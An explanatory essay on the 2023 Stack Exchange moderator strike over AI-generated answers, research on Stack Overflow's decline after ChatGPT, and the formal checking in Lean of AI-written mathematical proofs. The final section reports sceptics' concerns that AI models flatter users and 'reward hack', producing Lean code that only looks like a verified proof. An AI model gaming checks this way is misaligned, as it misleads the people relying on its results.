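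A day later the company published a shorter version. It now required moderators to meet "a very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone, and it ruled out writing style and behaviour as evidence. It omitted the private instructions to accept almost nothing except a user's own admission and to decline readers' reports. The moderators could not publish the private text, so they could say only that the two versions differed. One of them, on the Unix & Linux site, wrote that staff had privately forbidden deletions as well as suspensions.

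On 1 June moderators began organising in a private Discord channel. They published an open letter on 5 June and called a strike. Strikers stopped handling flags and closing questions, among other things. They wanted the company to retract the policy, let them enforce the sites' bans again, publish the private instruction, and discuss future changes openly before making them. They also asked it to stop being dishonest about its relationship with its volunteers.

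Charcoal, a volunteer group, switched off SmokeDetector, its program for finding spam across the network. DevClass quoted the group's notice that it would "remain shut down until this AI policy is dropped". Mithical, a moderator who helped write the open letter, said that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*.

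The company told DevClass that 11% of moderators had stopped some of their work, and later told IT Brew that 22% had. The network had 538 moderators at the time, so the share rose from about 59 people to about 118. The company called this a small number in both statements, but the work was very unevenly spread. On Stack Overflow, a moderator called Zoe counted 15 of the 24 active moderators as on strike, and she told DevClass that the rest had no chance of keeping up. More than 1,600 people eventually signed the letter, most of them ordinary users.

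### What each side feared

Philippe Beaudette, the vice president who posts as Philippe, told DevClass that suspensions had risen dramatically among users who had posted little or nothing before. He said people who had written their own questions and answers were losing access to the site. If he was right, the site was driving away newcomers, some of whom would have become its experts. The company was also under pressure. Its traffic was falling, and it had laid off a tenth of its staff on 10 May.

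Facts that came out later support part of this case. Stack Overflow's moderators gathered data showing that a significant share of the people they had warned or suspended did not know about the ban. Staff also had internal guidance almost never to contact a moderator about a disputed decision, so they upheld such decisions by default. Moderators had been sending suspended users to staff, believing that someone would investigate. An innocent newcomer could therefore be suspended for 30 days without warning, and staff might then reject the appeal without asking the moderator for reasons.

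However, the company could have fixed its appeals procedure and ended the 30-day suspensions without stopping enforcement. *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* reprints the help centre text that had endorsed those suspensions. Its writer, a former community manager at the company, thought the suspensions were out of line with the network's usual practice and doubted that most moderators were fighting to keep them.

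The moderators mainly feared a flood of plausible answers that they would have to judge one at a time, unpaid. They also thought the company's tests of AI detectors were irrelevant, because moderators mostly relied on other signs. The Unix & Linux moderator added that staff could not name a confirmed wrongful suspension, but staff had no reliable way to find such cases.

The instruction also made the rule against plagiarism hard to apply. Passing off a chatbot's text as one's own was plagiarism, but moderators could act only if the user admitted using the chatbot. One moderator complained that a user who admitted it was no longer hiding the source, and so was no longer plagiarizing.

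Some users opposed the strike. One on Unix & Linux argued that readers would suffer most, and that moderators should let the company try its policy and, if necessary, fail. He also pointed out that the company had data moderators lacked, such as how quickly someone posted a long answer after opening a question. Another user replied that a strike would give the company that chance to try its policy.

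### Who pays for an answer

Suppose the user in the earlier example, who posts 30 chatbot answers in an afternoon, spends a minute producing each one. Each answer takes 15 minutes to check, and 20 of them get one upvote each. These numbers are invented, but they show how a quality rule divides the work and the rewards.

| | Gains | Pays |
|---|---|---|
| The poster | 200 reputation points | Half an hour |
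| The volunteers | No points or money | Seven and a half hours of checking |
| The company | 30 more answers to attract visitors | No wages for the checking |
| Readers | Help from the correct answers | Time lost on wrong answers that slip through |

Economists call a cost an externality if it falls on people other than those whose decision causes it. The poster weighs half an hour against 200 points and has no reason to consider the seven and a half hours. The company weighs the activity on its sites against its own expenses, which do not include the volunteers' time. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that Reddit's volunteer moderators did at least $3.4 million worth of work in 2020, at the median wage for comparable services.

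The company does lose if wrong answers drive readers away, but that loss comes slowly and is hard to trace to any particular answer. A fall in active users shows up within weeks, which probably made the harm from suspensions look more urgent than the harm from bad answers.

Moderators do not bear all the consequences of their decisions either. If they judge the poster once, in 15 minutes, and delete everything, they save more than seven hours. If they are wrong about who wrote the answers, the user loses the work and the company loses a contributor. Zoe told DevClass that volunteers generally regard traffic as "the company's problem". Each side therefore preferred the rule under which most of the mistakes harmed someone else, although each also had honest reasons for its preference.

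The strike shifted some of the work of checking to the company, whose staff had to remove spam that volunteers and their software would normally have caught. Readers also saw more spam.

*Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* compares Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators with the paid moderators at social media companies. A paid moderator enforces whatever rules the employer sets. Volunteers are unpaid and know their subjects, but they can leave at any time, so the company has to keep their trust. The writer thinks the company had neglected to do that.

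### How far AI caused the strike

Wu and colleagues found that many volunteers had lost this trust years before ChatGPT. In September 2019 the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica Cellio, without warning, and an employee then discussed her case with a reporter. Several moderators resigned in protest. Others prepared to strike in February 2020 but held off after a new executive, Teresa Dietrich, announced progress towards a reconciliation. The company promised to let moderators comment on new policies. Dietrich left in April 2023, and five weeks later the company issued the AI instruction without letting moderators comment first.

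The researchers conclude that AI triggered the strike but was not its only cause. A former moderator told them that if the AI problem had arisen in 2015, "I don't think a strike would have occurred". Others complained of vague announcements, neglected moderation tools and decisions by staff who had never used the sites.

The study draws on 2,070 messages from Meta Stack Exchange, the network's common discussion site, and on 14 interviews. The messages come from 15 discussions that contained certain keywords and had at least ten upvotes or downvotes. To find interviewees, the researchers contacted 195 people, 24 of whom replied, and advertised on a Discord server that moderators had created during the strike. The interviewees were six ordinary users, six current or former moderators and two other former employees. Nearly all had long been active on the network, and none represented the company's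 current management.

A sample like this is good for finding out what reasons people had. A random selection of 14 strikers would have only about a 4% chance of missing a reason shared by a fifth of all strikers. But these 14 were not randomly selected, and people with strong feelings about the company were probably more likely to reply, so the interviews cannot show how common each reason was. They also took place 14 to 22 months after the strike began, and later quarrels with the company may have affected people's memories. Nor can people reliably say what they would have done in an imaginary 2015.

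Evidence beyond the interviews also supports this conclusion. In 2020, moderators nearly went on strike over a governance dispute that did not involve AI. During the 2023 strike, Mithical told IT Brew that AI was one of several points of tension. In *Reshaping platform governmentality*, Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026) also interpret the strike as a power struggle between the platform's owner and its volunteers.

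However, Charcoal's notice mentioned only the AI policy, and changing that policy was the strikers' most specific demand. The older grievances probably explain why people were ready to strike, and the AI policy probably explains why they did so in June 2023. The policy mattered so much because it combined both complaints. The company had made the decision without the volunteers, and the decision gave them more work.

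### The missing data dump

Two days into the strike, another dispute broke out because the June data dump had not appeared. The data dump was a copy of all the sites' public questions and answers, which the company published every three months on the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library.

Users' posts carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and sell them, provided the copier credits the author and keeps the same licence. With the dump, volunteers could in principle take everything they had written and start again elsewhere. Joel Spolsky, the company's co-founder, had once described it as protection in case a future owner ruined the site. MathOverflow has a contract that lets it leave with its data, but for most of the network the dump was the nearest equivalent.

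The date of the shutdown matters for its part in the strike, but Wu and colleagues give 7 June in their timeline and March in their text. March is correct. AMtwo, the database engineer who turned off the upload, dates the order to 28 March 2023 and reproduces the conversation with the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar. AMtwo warned him that someone would notice and suggested explaining the change publicly first. Nobody explained it, and the company laid AMtwo off in May. On 7 June a user pointed out that the new copy was missing.

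Users discovered the shutdown on 7 June, so it can hardly have been a reason for striking on 5 June, although Wu and colleagues list it among the grievances that led to the strike. It did give people another reason to join the strike or stay on it, especially those who cared more about free access than about moderation. A former moderator and community manager told Wu and colleagues that many people would have accepted the company charging commercial users, but not withholding the data from researchers and the public.

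The company's explanations did not match well. Its chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, said it had stopped the dump to protect the data from misuse by companies building language models, according to DevClass. A few days later, Philippe said the company had only paused it to learn who was using it and how. One user asked how withholding a file could reveal who downloaded it. AMtwo's transcript partly supports Philippe's account, because Chandrasekar asked whether the company knew who was downloading the data. The company didn't know, because the Internet Archive requires no login.

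*The data dump diversion* (2023), by a former employee, argues that the pause could not have achieved much, because AI companies could still copy the pages directly from the sites. The writer had also heard that the company's engineers helped reverse the decision. Philippe announced the reversal on 13 June, and the upload was complete by the evening of 16 June.

### What the agreement changed

The strikers elected three representatives, who negotiated with three staff members on a private Discord server for several weeks. On 26 July the company published its May instruction in full. It had been willing to publish it earlier, but some moderators objected while the rule was still in force, because dishonest users would have learned exactly what to deny.

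The two sides announced their agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange rescinded the May policy, calling it "obviously flawed in a number of ways", and moderators could again act on signs other than a confession. The company also promised to test how well moderators recognise machine-generated text, with methods rigorous enough for publication. Most of the other terms were about how it would make decisions:

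- **Review:** Moderators get at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network before it takes effect.
- **Public rules:** Staff cannot order moderators to act against users without a public policy. They can keep details private if publishing them would help people to evade the rules.
- **Software:** Staff must ask for feedback on major changes while there is still time to alter them.
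- **Appeals:** Staff will investigate complaints about moderators and, if necessary, ask the moderator for reasons.
- **Press:** Any statement about moderation needs approval from the team that works with the volunteers.
- **Data:** The company will keep the data dump and its other public data services free.

Moderators also gained a procedure for deciding whether the company had broken its agreement with them. If they find a breach, the company must undo it and apologise publicly. Under the provisional thresholds, at least 20% of moderators had to vote and 90% of voters had to agree. With 541 moderators at the time, that meant about 108 voters, with 97 voting against the company. At that minimum turnout, twelve dissenters would have been enough to block a finding.

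These numbers are hard to reach. About 125 moderators had signed the strike letter, so a vote might have succeeded at the height of the dispute. But only 50 moderators voted in the poll on whether to end the strike. All 50 voted to end it, as did 130 of the 137 people in a separate poll for the wider community. The organisers ended the call to strike on 7 August, though individuals could stay out longer.

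The agreement gave volunteers more control over their workload and restored the quicker method of judging users instead of individual answers. But checking was still unpaid, and posters still earned the same points for an unchecked answer.

### How well it held

The moderators' control over AI answers has lasted best. Stack Overflow's ban is still in force, and the company needed the consent of each site's moderators even for its 2025 experiment with AI-written answers.

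The company has kept its promise about data less well. In July 2024 it began moving the dump from the Internet Archive to its own servers. AMtwo accused it of stopping the old uploads before the new system was ready, and of trying to forbid commercial use that the licence allows. The company had also promised to ask users what they needed from the dump, but AMtwo said the company's survey covered only a different data service. The company replied that most people could still get the data. That may satisfy a narrow reading of its promise to keep the dump free, but volunteers could no longer rely on the company to send regular copies to an outside library. One user asked in August 2024 for a complete backup, after Philippe had said this was possible, and was still waiting a year later.

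Complaints about consultation soon returned as well. In April 2024, a serving Stack Overflow moderator wrote in *How to fix Stack Overflow* that the company had announced "a long series of poorly thought-through features and changes" since the dispute. This is one moderator's view, but *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* provides wider evidence of distrust. It followed users' reactions to the company's AI plans from April 2023 to July 2025. All four announcements it examined received more downvotes than upvotes, with net scores ranging from −131 for the 2025 developer survey to −1,065 for the partnership with OpenAI. Many users felt that the company had not consulted them, and the comments about trust and representation were negative throughout.

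The researchers closely analysed 81 posts by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, who made up 9% of active users. These users are the most likely to check answers, so their distrust matters even if others don't share it. But the study doesn't test whether the company kept the agreement, which gave the strikers a say in the rules they enforced but not in how the company used the answers they had checked. Licensing data to an AI company isn't a moderation policy and doesn't necessarily change the software, so the company could announce such a deal without consultation and still observe the main terms on policy and software.

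Some volunteers gave up on the company and moved to Codidact, a nonprofit alternative that users started after the events of 2019, but it has remained small. "Communities don't migrate. Communities fragment," a former moderator told Wu and colleagues. Volunteers had no comparable site to move to, so they depended mainly on the threat to stop working. That threat was powerful in 2023 because Stack Overflow's queues filled up so quickly. The site now receives so few questions that the company could probably withstand a similar strike much more easily.

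## What happened to questions, answers and contributors

When the moderators wrote the ban, Stack Overflow was receiving more than 3,600 new questions a day. It now receives about 32. Many people probably left because getting an answer from a chatbot took less effort. The ban may also have driven some contributors away, but the site was shrinking long before chatbots or the ban.

### The monthly count

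Anyone can count the site's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's databases. Cornelißen gives the results of one such search, with data up to 24 October 2026:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
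| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |
| October 2026, to the 24th | 808 |

The count fell by 77% between December 2024 and December 2025, and by another 77% over the next nine months. It may now be levelling off, since October was on course for about 1,040.

These figures leave out deleted questions. Users and moderators have had years to delete questions from 2014 and only weeks to delete recent ones, so the true decline is probably steeper than the table shows. Counts also change after a month ends. For July 2026, the marketing news site PPC Land reported 1,442 questions and Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) reported 1,304, but by late October the count had fallen to 1,175.

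Later deletions can't explain every discrepancy, because they only lower a count. For December 2025, the news site Techzine reported 3,862 questions and PPC Land reported 3,314, but Cornelißen's later figure was higher, at 4,166. Some of these searches probably counted different things. A single month's figure may therefore be quite inaccurate, but no plausible error is large enough to explain a 99% fall.

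### Comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites

The number of answers also fell. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 543,533 answers before ChatGPT's release and 425,391 after it, a drop of 22%. The number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%. The site was already in decline, so before-and-after counts can't show how much of these drops ChatGPT caused.

Economists often handle this problem with difference-in-differences. They find a similar group that the event hardly affected and use it to estimate what would have happened without the event. Suppose one site falls from 1,000 posts a week to 700 after ChatGPT's release, while a similar site whose users can't get ChatGPT falls from 200 to 180, a 10% drop. Without ChatGPT, the first site would presumably also have lost 10% and ended at 900. The estimated effect is the difference between 900 and 700, a 22% drop.

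The method assumes that both sites would otherwise have changed in the same proportion. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before the event, but not whether they would have continued to. If ChatGPT also took users from the second site, the estimate is too small. If something else happened to the first site at the same time, the estimate includes that effect too.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four other sites. The Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault serve programmers in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. Mathematics and MathOverflow cover a subject at which the free version of ChatGPT was still bad.

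Over the first six months, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer questions and answers than predicted from the comparison sites, with a margin of error from about 5% to 24%. For questions alone, the estimated drop was 10%, just short of statistical significance. The overall gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. The researchers treat 25% as a lower bound because ChatGPT probably had some effect on the comparison sites too.

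Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year. Before that, by the paper's own figures, they had been falling by about 7,000 a year. The drop is therefore closer to three years of the earlier decline than to the more than five years the paper reports.

Other teams reached similar results. Xue, Wang and colleagues estimated in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions by 14.09% on average and by 27.88% by May 2023. An earlier conference paper by the same team, *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*, put the average at only 2.6%. The effect grew over time, so a study that ended sooner would find a smaller drop, but a difference this large suggests that the choice of method mattered too.

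All these estimates stop in 2023 because the comparison sites soon no longer showed what would have happened without chatbots. Models at least as good as the original ChatGPT became available in Russia and China, and newer ones became much better at mathematics. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had data up to spring 2024 but decided not to extend their analysis. There is good evidence that ChatGPT caused a substantial part of the early fall, but no comparable estimate of its effect on the much larger fall since.

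MathOverflow accumulated about 300,000 questions and answers from its start in 2009 until early June 2023, or roughly 1,800 a month, while Stack Overflow accumulated 58 million. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, neither mathematics site had a drop like Stack Overflow's. Running the monthly search on MathOverflow's database for 2025 and 2026 would help test whether people leave a site once a chatbot can answer their questions. If the number of questions began to fall only when models became good at research mathematics, that would be strong evidence that they do.

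### Which questions disappeared

Easy questions declined faster than hard ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sampled 30 questions about the programming language Python for each day from late 2020 to late 2025 and had an AI model sort them by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex.

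The shift was strongest in subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered thoroughly, such as loops and common tools for extracting data from web pages. Models had plenty of posts on these subjects to learn from. In rarely discussed subjects, the share of basic questions didn't change significantly. The business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li that found a similar result. Posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, and within seven months questions that combined areas of knowledge in new ways made up 40.9% of all posts.

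These are shares of a shrinking total, so a larger share of hard questions doesn't mean that people now post more of them. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025 (86%), and basic questions fell by about 99%. Either people now take most of their difficult questions to the models as well, or the people who used to ask them went elsewhere.

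The evidence on quality is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes posts received up to May 2023. Xue and colleagues, who looked only at questions, found that average quality rose substantially. They give two reasons: weaker questions were more likely to disappear, and people who had already consulted ChatGPT may have had more time to write a good question.

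Volunteers now have much less to check, though each answer probably takes longer to check. If each question drew 0.74 answers, as in 2023, and each check took 15 minutes, checking the answers to September 2026's questions would take about 180 hours. About 40 specialists could do that in a month by giving an hour a week each. Checking the answers from December 2022 would have taken thousands of specialists giving the same time.

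### The effect of the ban itself

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the chatbot's release, so the studies above measured the effects of the chatbot and the ban together. The ban could have reduced activity because moderators deleted answers, some users had nothing to post without a chatbot, and others may have left because of wrongful suspensions.

Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, in *Unraveling the Impact*, tried to isolate the ban's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a forum on the discussion site Reddit. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more linguistically complex and more positive in tone relative to those on AskProgramming, and they received more upvotes. The wording of questions didn't noticeably change. But users posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people seem to have contributed for the first time.

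The comparison with Reddit would cancel out ChatGPT's effect only if ChatGPT had changed both sites equally, which it probably didn't. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that activity fell on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release but not in Reddit's developer communities. They suggest that social ties protected Reddit, where people come for company as well as answers. Stack Overflow would therefore have lost posts relative to AskProgramming even without the ban, and some or all of the fall that Borwankar and colleagues found may be due to ChatGPT rather than the ban.

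They used two further tests. The first was Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in spring 2023, which came at a different time from both the chatbot's release and Stack Overflow's ban. The block is useful for checking the finding about how people write answers, since Italians had to write their own for a while. It is less useful for the number of posts, because someone who loses ChatGPT entirely has a new reason to ask on Stack Overflow, while someone who is only barred from posting its output there can still consult it in private. Some Italians also got around the block, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research that found a jump in the use of tools for doing so.

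The second test was an experiment in which 440 people responded to imagined scenarios. When the site in the scenario restricted AI content, participants put more effort into showing what they knew. This supports the idea that a ban can lead people to write fuller answers, but the experiment can't show whether they would also write fewer of them.

The better votes also have simpler explanations. If moderators delete weak answers, the average improves without anyone writing better. The same happens if easy questions disappear and the remaining ones need longer replies.

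Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, compared Stack Exchange sites that banned AI content with a weighted mix of sites that didn't, chosen to match each banning site's earlier record. Everyone on these sites had access to ChatGPT, so this comparison better separates the effects of the ban from those of the chatbot. Like Borwankar and colleagues, they found fewer questions and answers after a ban, but they also found that quality fell and that fewer askers got their problem solved.

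Their explanation is that people partly replaced the missing AI answers with human ones that were even worse on average. Askers then got fewer and poorer answers and had less reason to ask, especially if they had good questions. If this is right, the ban made answers worse, which is the opposite of what the moderators intended.

Sites were more likely to ban AI content if users were flooding them with chatbot answers, which happened most where ChatGPT could produce something plausible. Visitors to those sites could also switch to ChatGPT most easily, so part of the decline that Wang and Zheng attribute to bans may come from this difference between the sites. The disagreement about quality is harder to resolve, partly because votes measure what readers liked, and readers often like wrong answers.

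Deleted answers can explain little of the 15% drop in posts. The company estimated that 2.5% of answers were machine-generated, so even removing all of them would have caused only a small part of the drop. The rule could have had a larger effect only if it had led many people to stop posting.

The timing of the later declines also counts against the ban as a major cause. PPC Land's yearly totals show questions falling by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, while the rule stayed much the same. But the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow surveys reported in its *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

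### Experts who stopped answering

Experienced users cut back too, and a site that relies on specialists to check answers can least afford to lose them. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the change for users with different numbers of earlier posts, compared with similar users on three of the other sites:

| Earlier posts | Change in posting |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1–10 | −22% |
| 11–100 | −22% |
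| More than 100 | −15% |

Researchers disagree about whether the fall among first-time users was small. Burtch and colleagues found a sharp drop in posts by new users, and Xue and colleagues found that the site attracted fewer new users and kept fewer of those it had. There is more agreement that the loss went well beyond beginners.

Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland's business school, followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), users with little reputation tended to leave first. But after 2022, users with high reputation left at a rising rate, while the rate for the others didn't rise in the same way, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

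Ching calls the cause "signal compression". If a chatbot lets anybody produce an answer that looks expert, real experts get less recognition for theirs, and some decide answering isn't worth the effort. This extends Spence's theory of signals, adding that more able workers may stop applying for jobs once education no longer sets them apart.

This is plausible, but the departures alone don't show why people left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users reduced their answers more than their questions, and suggested another reason, that an answer brings its author less attention when fewer developers use the site. There were also fewer questions to answer, and the remaining ones were harder. Others may have left because of the older distrust of the company that Wu and colleagues describe.

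Comparing experts across the network could test Ching's explanation. If experts leave because chatbot answers hide their skill, fewer should leave sites whose moderators remove those answers. A ban should make little difference if experts leave because there is nobody left for them to help.

### A decline that began in 2014

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each month fell by almost half between March 2014 and ChatGPT's release. Critics often blame the way regular users treated newcomers. According to Huxiu, moderation became stricter from 2014, and users closed or voted down nearly half of new users' questions. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*, Behnam Bastani, who runs an AI company, said that "years of gatekeeping and moderator friction" had driven developers away.

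Developers also had more places to go. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* notes that they began joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram around 2020, where asking was more relaxed, and that others turned to video. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer, told ITPro that he now looks for help on GitHub, where software maintainers discuss problems with their software. The strict closing of questions also served to keep duplicate and unclear ones from using up the time of people who could answer, and a large archive of good answers leaves fewer new questions to ask.

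These explanations fit the slow decline before 2022 much better than the collapse after it. From March 2014 to November 2022, the monthly number of questions fell by about 7% a year on average. If it had continued to fall at that pace, Stack Overflow would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026, not 969. Schmalbach made the same point to ITPro, saying that people had always complained about closed questions but "kept using the site anyway".

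The older problems may still have sped up the collapse. Helic and Santos (2025), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, found that the site already had trouble keeping users before ChatGPT and that ChatGPT made this worse. A programmer who expects a cold reception has more reason to try a chatbot and less reason to return to the site. This would also help explain why Reddit's developer communities held up better, although they also differed from Stack Overflow in having no comparable ban on AI answers.

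### The company's reply

On 29 October 2026 the company's senior vice president of community responded to the latest claims that Stack Overflow was dead. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026) quotes the reply at length. Its main argument is that people still use the site's knowledge but reach it in other ways, often through AI tools trained on its posts. The public site is also only part of the business. The company licenses its data, sells Stack Internal, a product that organises a firm's own knowledge, and has opened a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents share and verify solutions.

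Chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar had made a similar case to ITPro earlier in the year. He said that more than 25,000 organisations used Stack Internal, and that a single chart of questions and answers couldn't show this.

Neither of them disputed the count. They were defending the company, which can do well while its public site shrinks. Old answers stay useful for a time, but somebody has to post new ones when software changes, and private chats with an AI tool don't add to the public archive. A lack of new answers also matters for the models that companies train on that archive.

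According to the reply, developers also report asking more advanced questions and visiting the site to verify AI answers. The evidence is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses. In 2023 the company recruited respondents through its own site and related ones, and 42% of respondents visited Stack Overflow every day. If it still recruits that way, the survey misses many of the people who have left. The survey also covers habits, so a developer who now brings only hard questions to the site can truthfully report asking more advanced ones while posting far fewer than before.

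## Mathematics after machines began to produce correct proofs

Chatbots were bad at research mathematics for much longer than at programming. One reason MathOverflow's *Gen AI policy* still gave for the site's ban in October 2025 was that models could not answer its questions consistently.

At the end of 2024 that was true. In *Capabilities and limits of AI on MathOverflow*, a post on the meta site, a computer scientist described giving about 15 unanswered questions to OpenAI's model o1. He got one solution and one useful lead. The other replies included an invented function that took him some time to see through, and a claim that two irrational numbers always have an irrational sum. (The square root of 2 and its negative add up to 0.)

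The claim is now out of date. In spring 2026 a language model solved a Paul Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, with a proof of less than a page. OpenAI then used AI to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Physics World reported both results. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers with new results from many branches of mathematics. Its models took an average of three hours per paper, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error.

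MathOverflow can therefore no longer defend its ban by arguing that AI can't do research mathematics. But the successes that companies announce don't show how often a current model would correctly answer an ordinary question on the site. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks any company that publishes many results at once to report how many problems of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. Somebody could also repeat the 2024 test with a current model and new questions.

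Correct proofs still have to be checked. In one case from the 2024 test, o1 took 58 seconds to give what later proved to be the right answer to a question about a matrix. The tester didn't have the patience to verify its long, dense algebraic proof, so he posted nothing, and the asker waited five days for an answer from a person.

### How Lean checks a proof

Formal verification makes the author of a proof supply every step that an ordinary proof leaves to the reader. It requires a language such as Lean, in which people or AI models can write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step:

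1. Somebody writes the theorem in Lean. The definitions come from Mathlib, a library that people have checked carefully, or are new if Mathlib lacks them.
2. A person or a model writes a proof, which Lean expands into a "proof object" containing every logical step.
3. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, goes through the proof object and accepts or rejects it.
4. Somebody makes sure that the proof doesn't use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, or add axioms of its own.
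5. Somebody who knows both Lean and the subject reads the theorem from step 1 and confirms that it is the one people wanted.

The kernel is the only part of this software that users have to trust. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, faults in the much larger programs that build the proof object don't affect the soundness of the check, and people can recheck the object on a separate machine. It also doesn't matter whether an expert, a beginner or a chatbot wrote the proof. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), gives this as the reason the system suits mathematics done with AI.

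The axioms matter because anyone can "prove" a theorem by assuming the hard part. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, reckoned that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A tool called Comparator automates much of step 4. According to its page in Lean's package index, it takes a file with the intended theorem, a file with the submitted proof, and a list of permitted axioms. It can also run a second kernel, in case the first has a bug.

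Step 5 still needs a person. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The theorem is about positive integers.

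If a mistake in formalizing a theorem made the statement false, the proof checker's kernel would reject any attempted proof, and the mistake would soon be noticed. A mistake that leaves the statement true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The largest check so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a finite group, and every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

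The company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version on 26 October 2026. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff spent 24 days directing dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code.

Formalization used to be far slower. Fifteen people once spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, a single part of the classification, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). The report is about a team whose AI system formalized that theorem and three others between January and August 2026. In early September, team member Zhou Yuan thought the full classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom finished it within eight weeks.

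The work also showed how far one can rely on human checking. Specialists had relied on the published proof for decades. Most of the faults Axiom found in it were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. One was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided it by taking a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

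Someone has to read the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, but nobody has to read the 43.1 million lines, which would take 82 years of nonstop reading at a minute a line. Buzzard puts the definitions at about 5,600 lines, or 93 hours at the same pace, and they come from a library that AI wrote. When he published his post on Xena in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

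He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If the code described one of the 26 groups wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete, and nobody could prove it complete. This argument is weaker for an error in the definition of "finite simple group". If that definition left some groups out, the theorem would cover less than it should and be easier to prove. But the definition is short, and many people can check it.

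### Distrust of AI-written Lean code

One of OpenAI's 722 results concerned the Partition Principle, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. OpenAI announced that the principle does not imply the axiom of choice, one of the standard assumptions of set theory. The set theorist Asaf Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky for solving the problem. In *Blog posts from 2026* (Karagila, 2026), he declined to send one and wrote that he had not read the Lean proof and did not intend to. Some readers thought this disqualified his other criticisms, so he wrote another post explaining why he distrusts Lean code from AI.

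He had already complained in January that chatbots try to please the user, and that they had helped people write papers whose mistakes were obvious only to those who knew the subject. This suggests that a model asked for a verified proof in Lean might produce something that only looks like one. Buzzard mentions two other arguments that sceptics use. Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug and may have more, and AI models sometimes "reward hack", meaning they satisfy a test without doing what it was for.

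Some of OpenAI's files show that the presence of Lean code proves little. Of 290 results that came with such code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily be misled. Well over half of the 722 papers have no formal proof of their main result.

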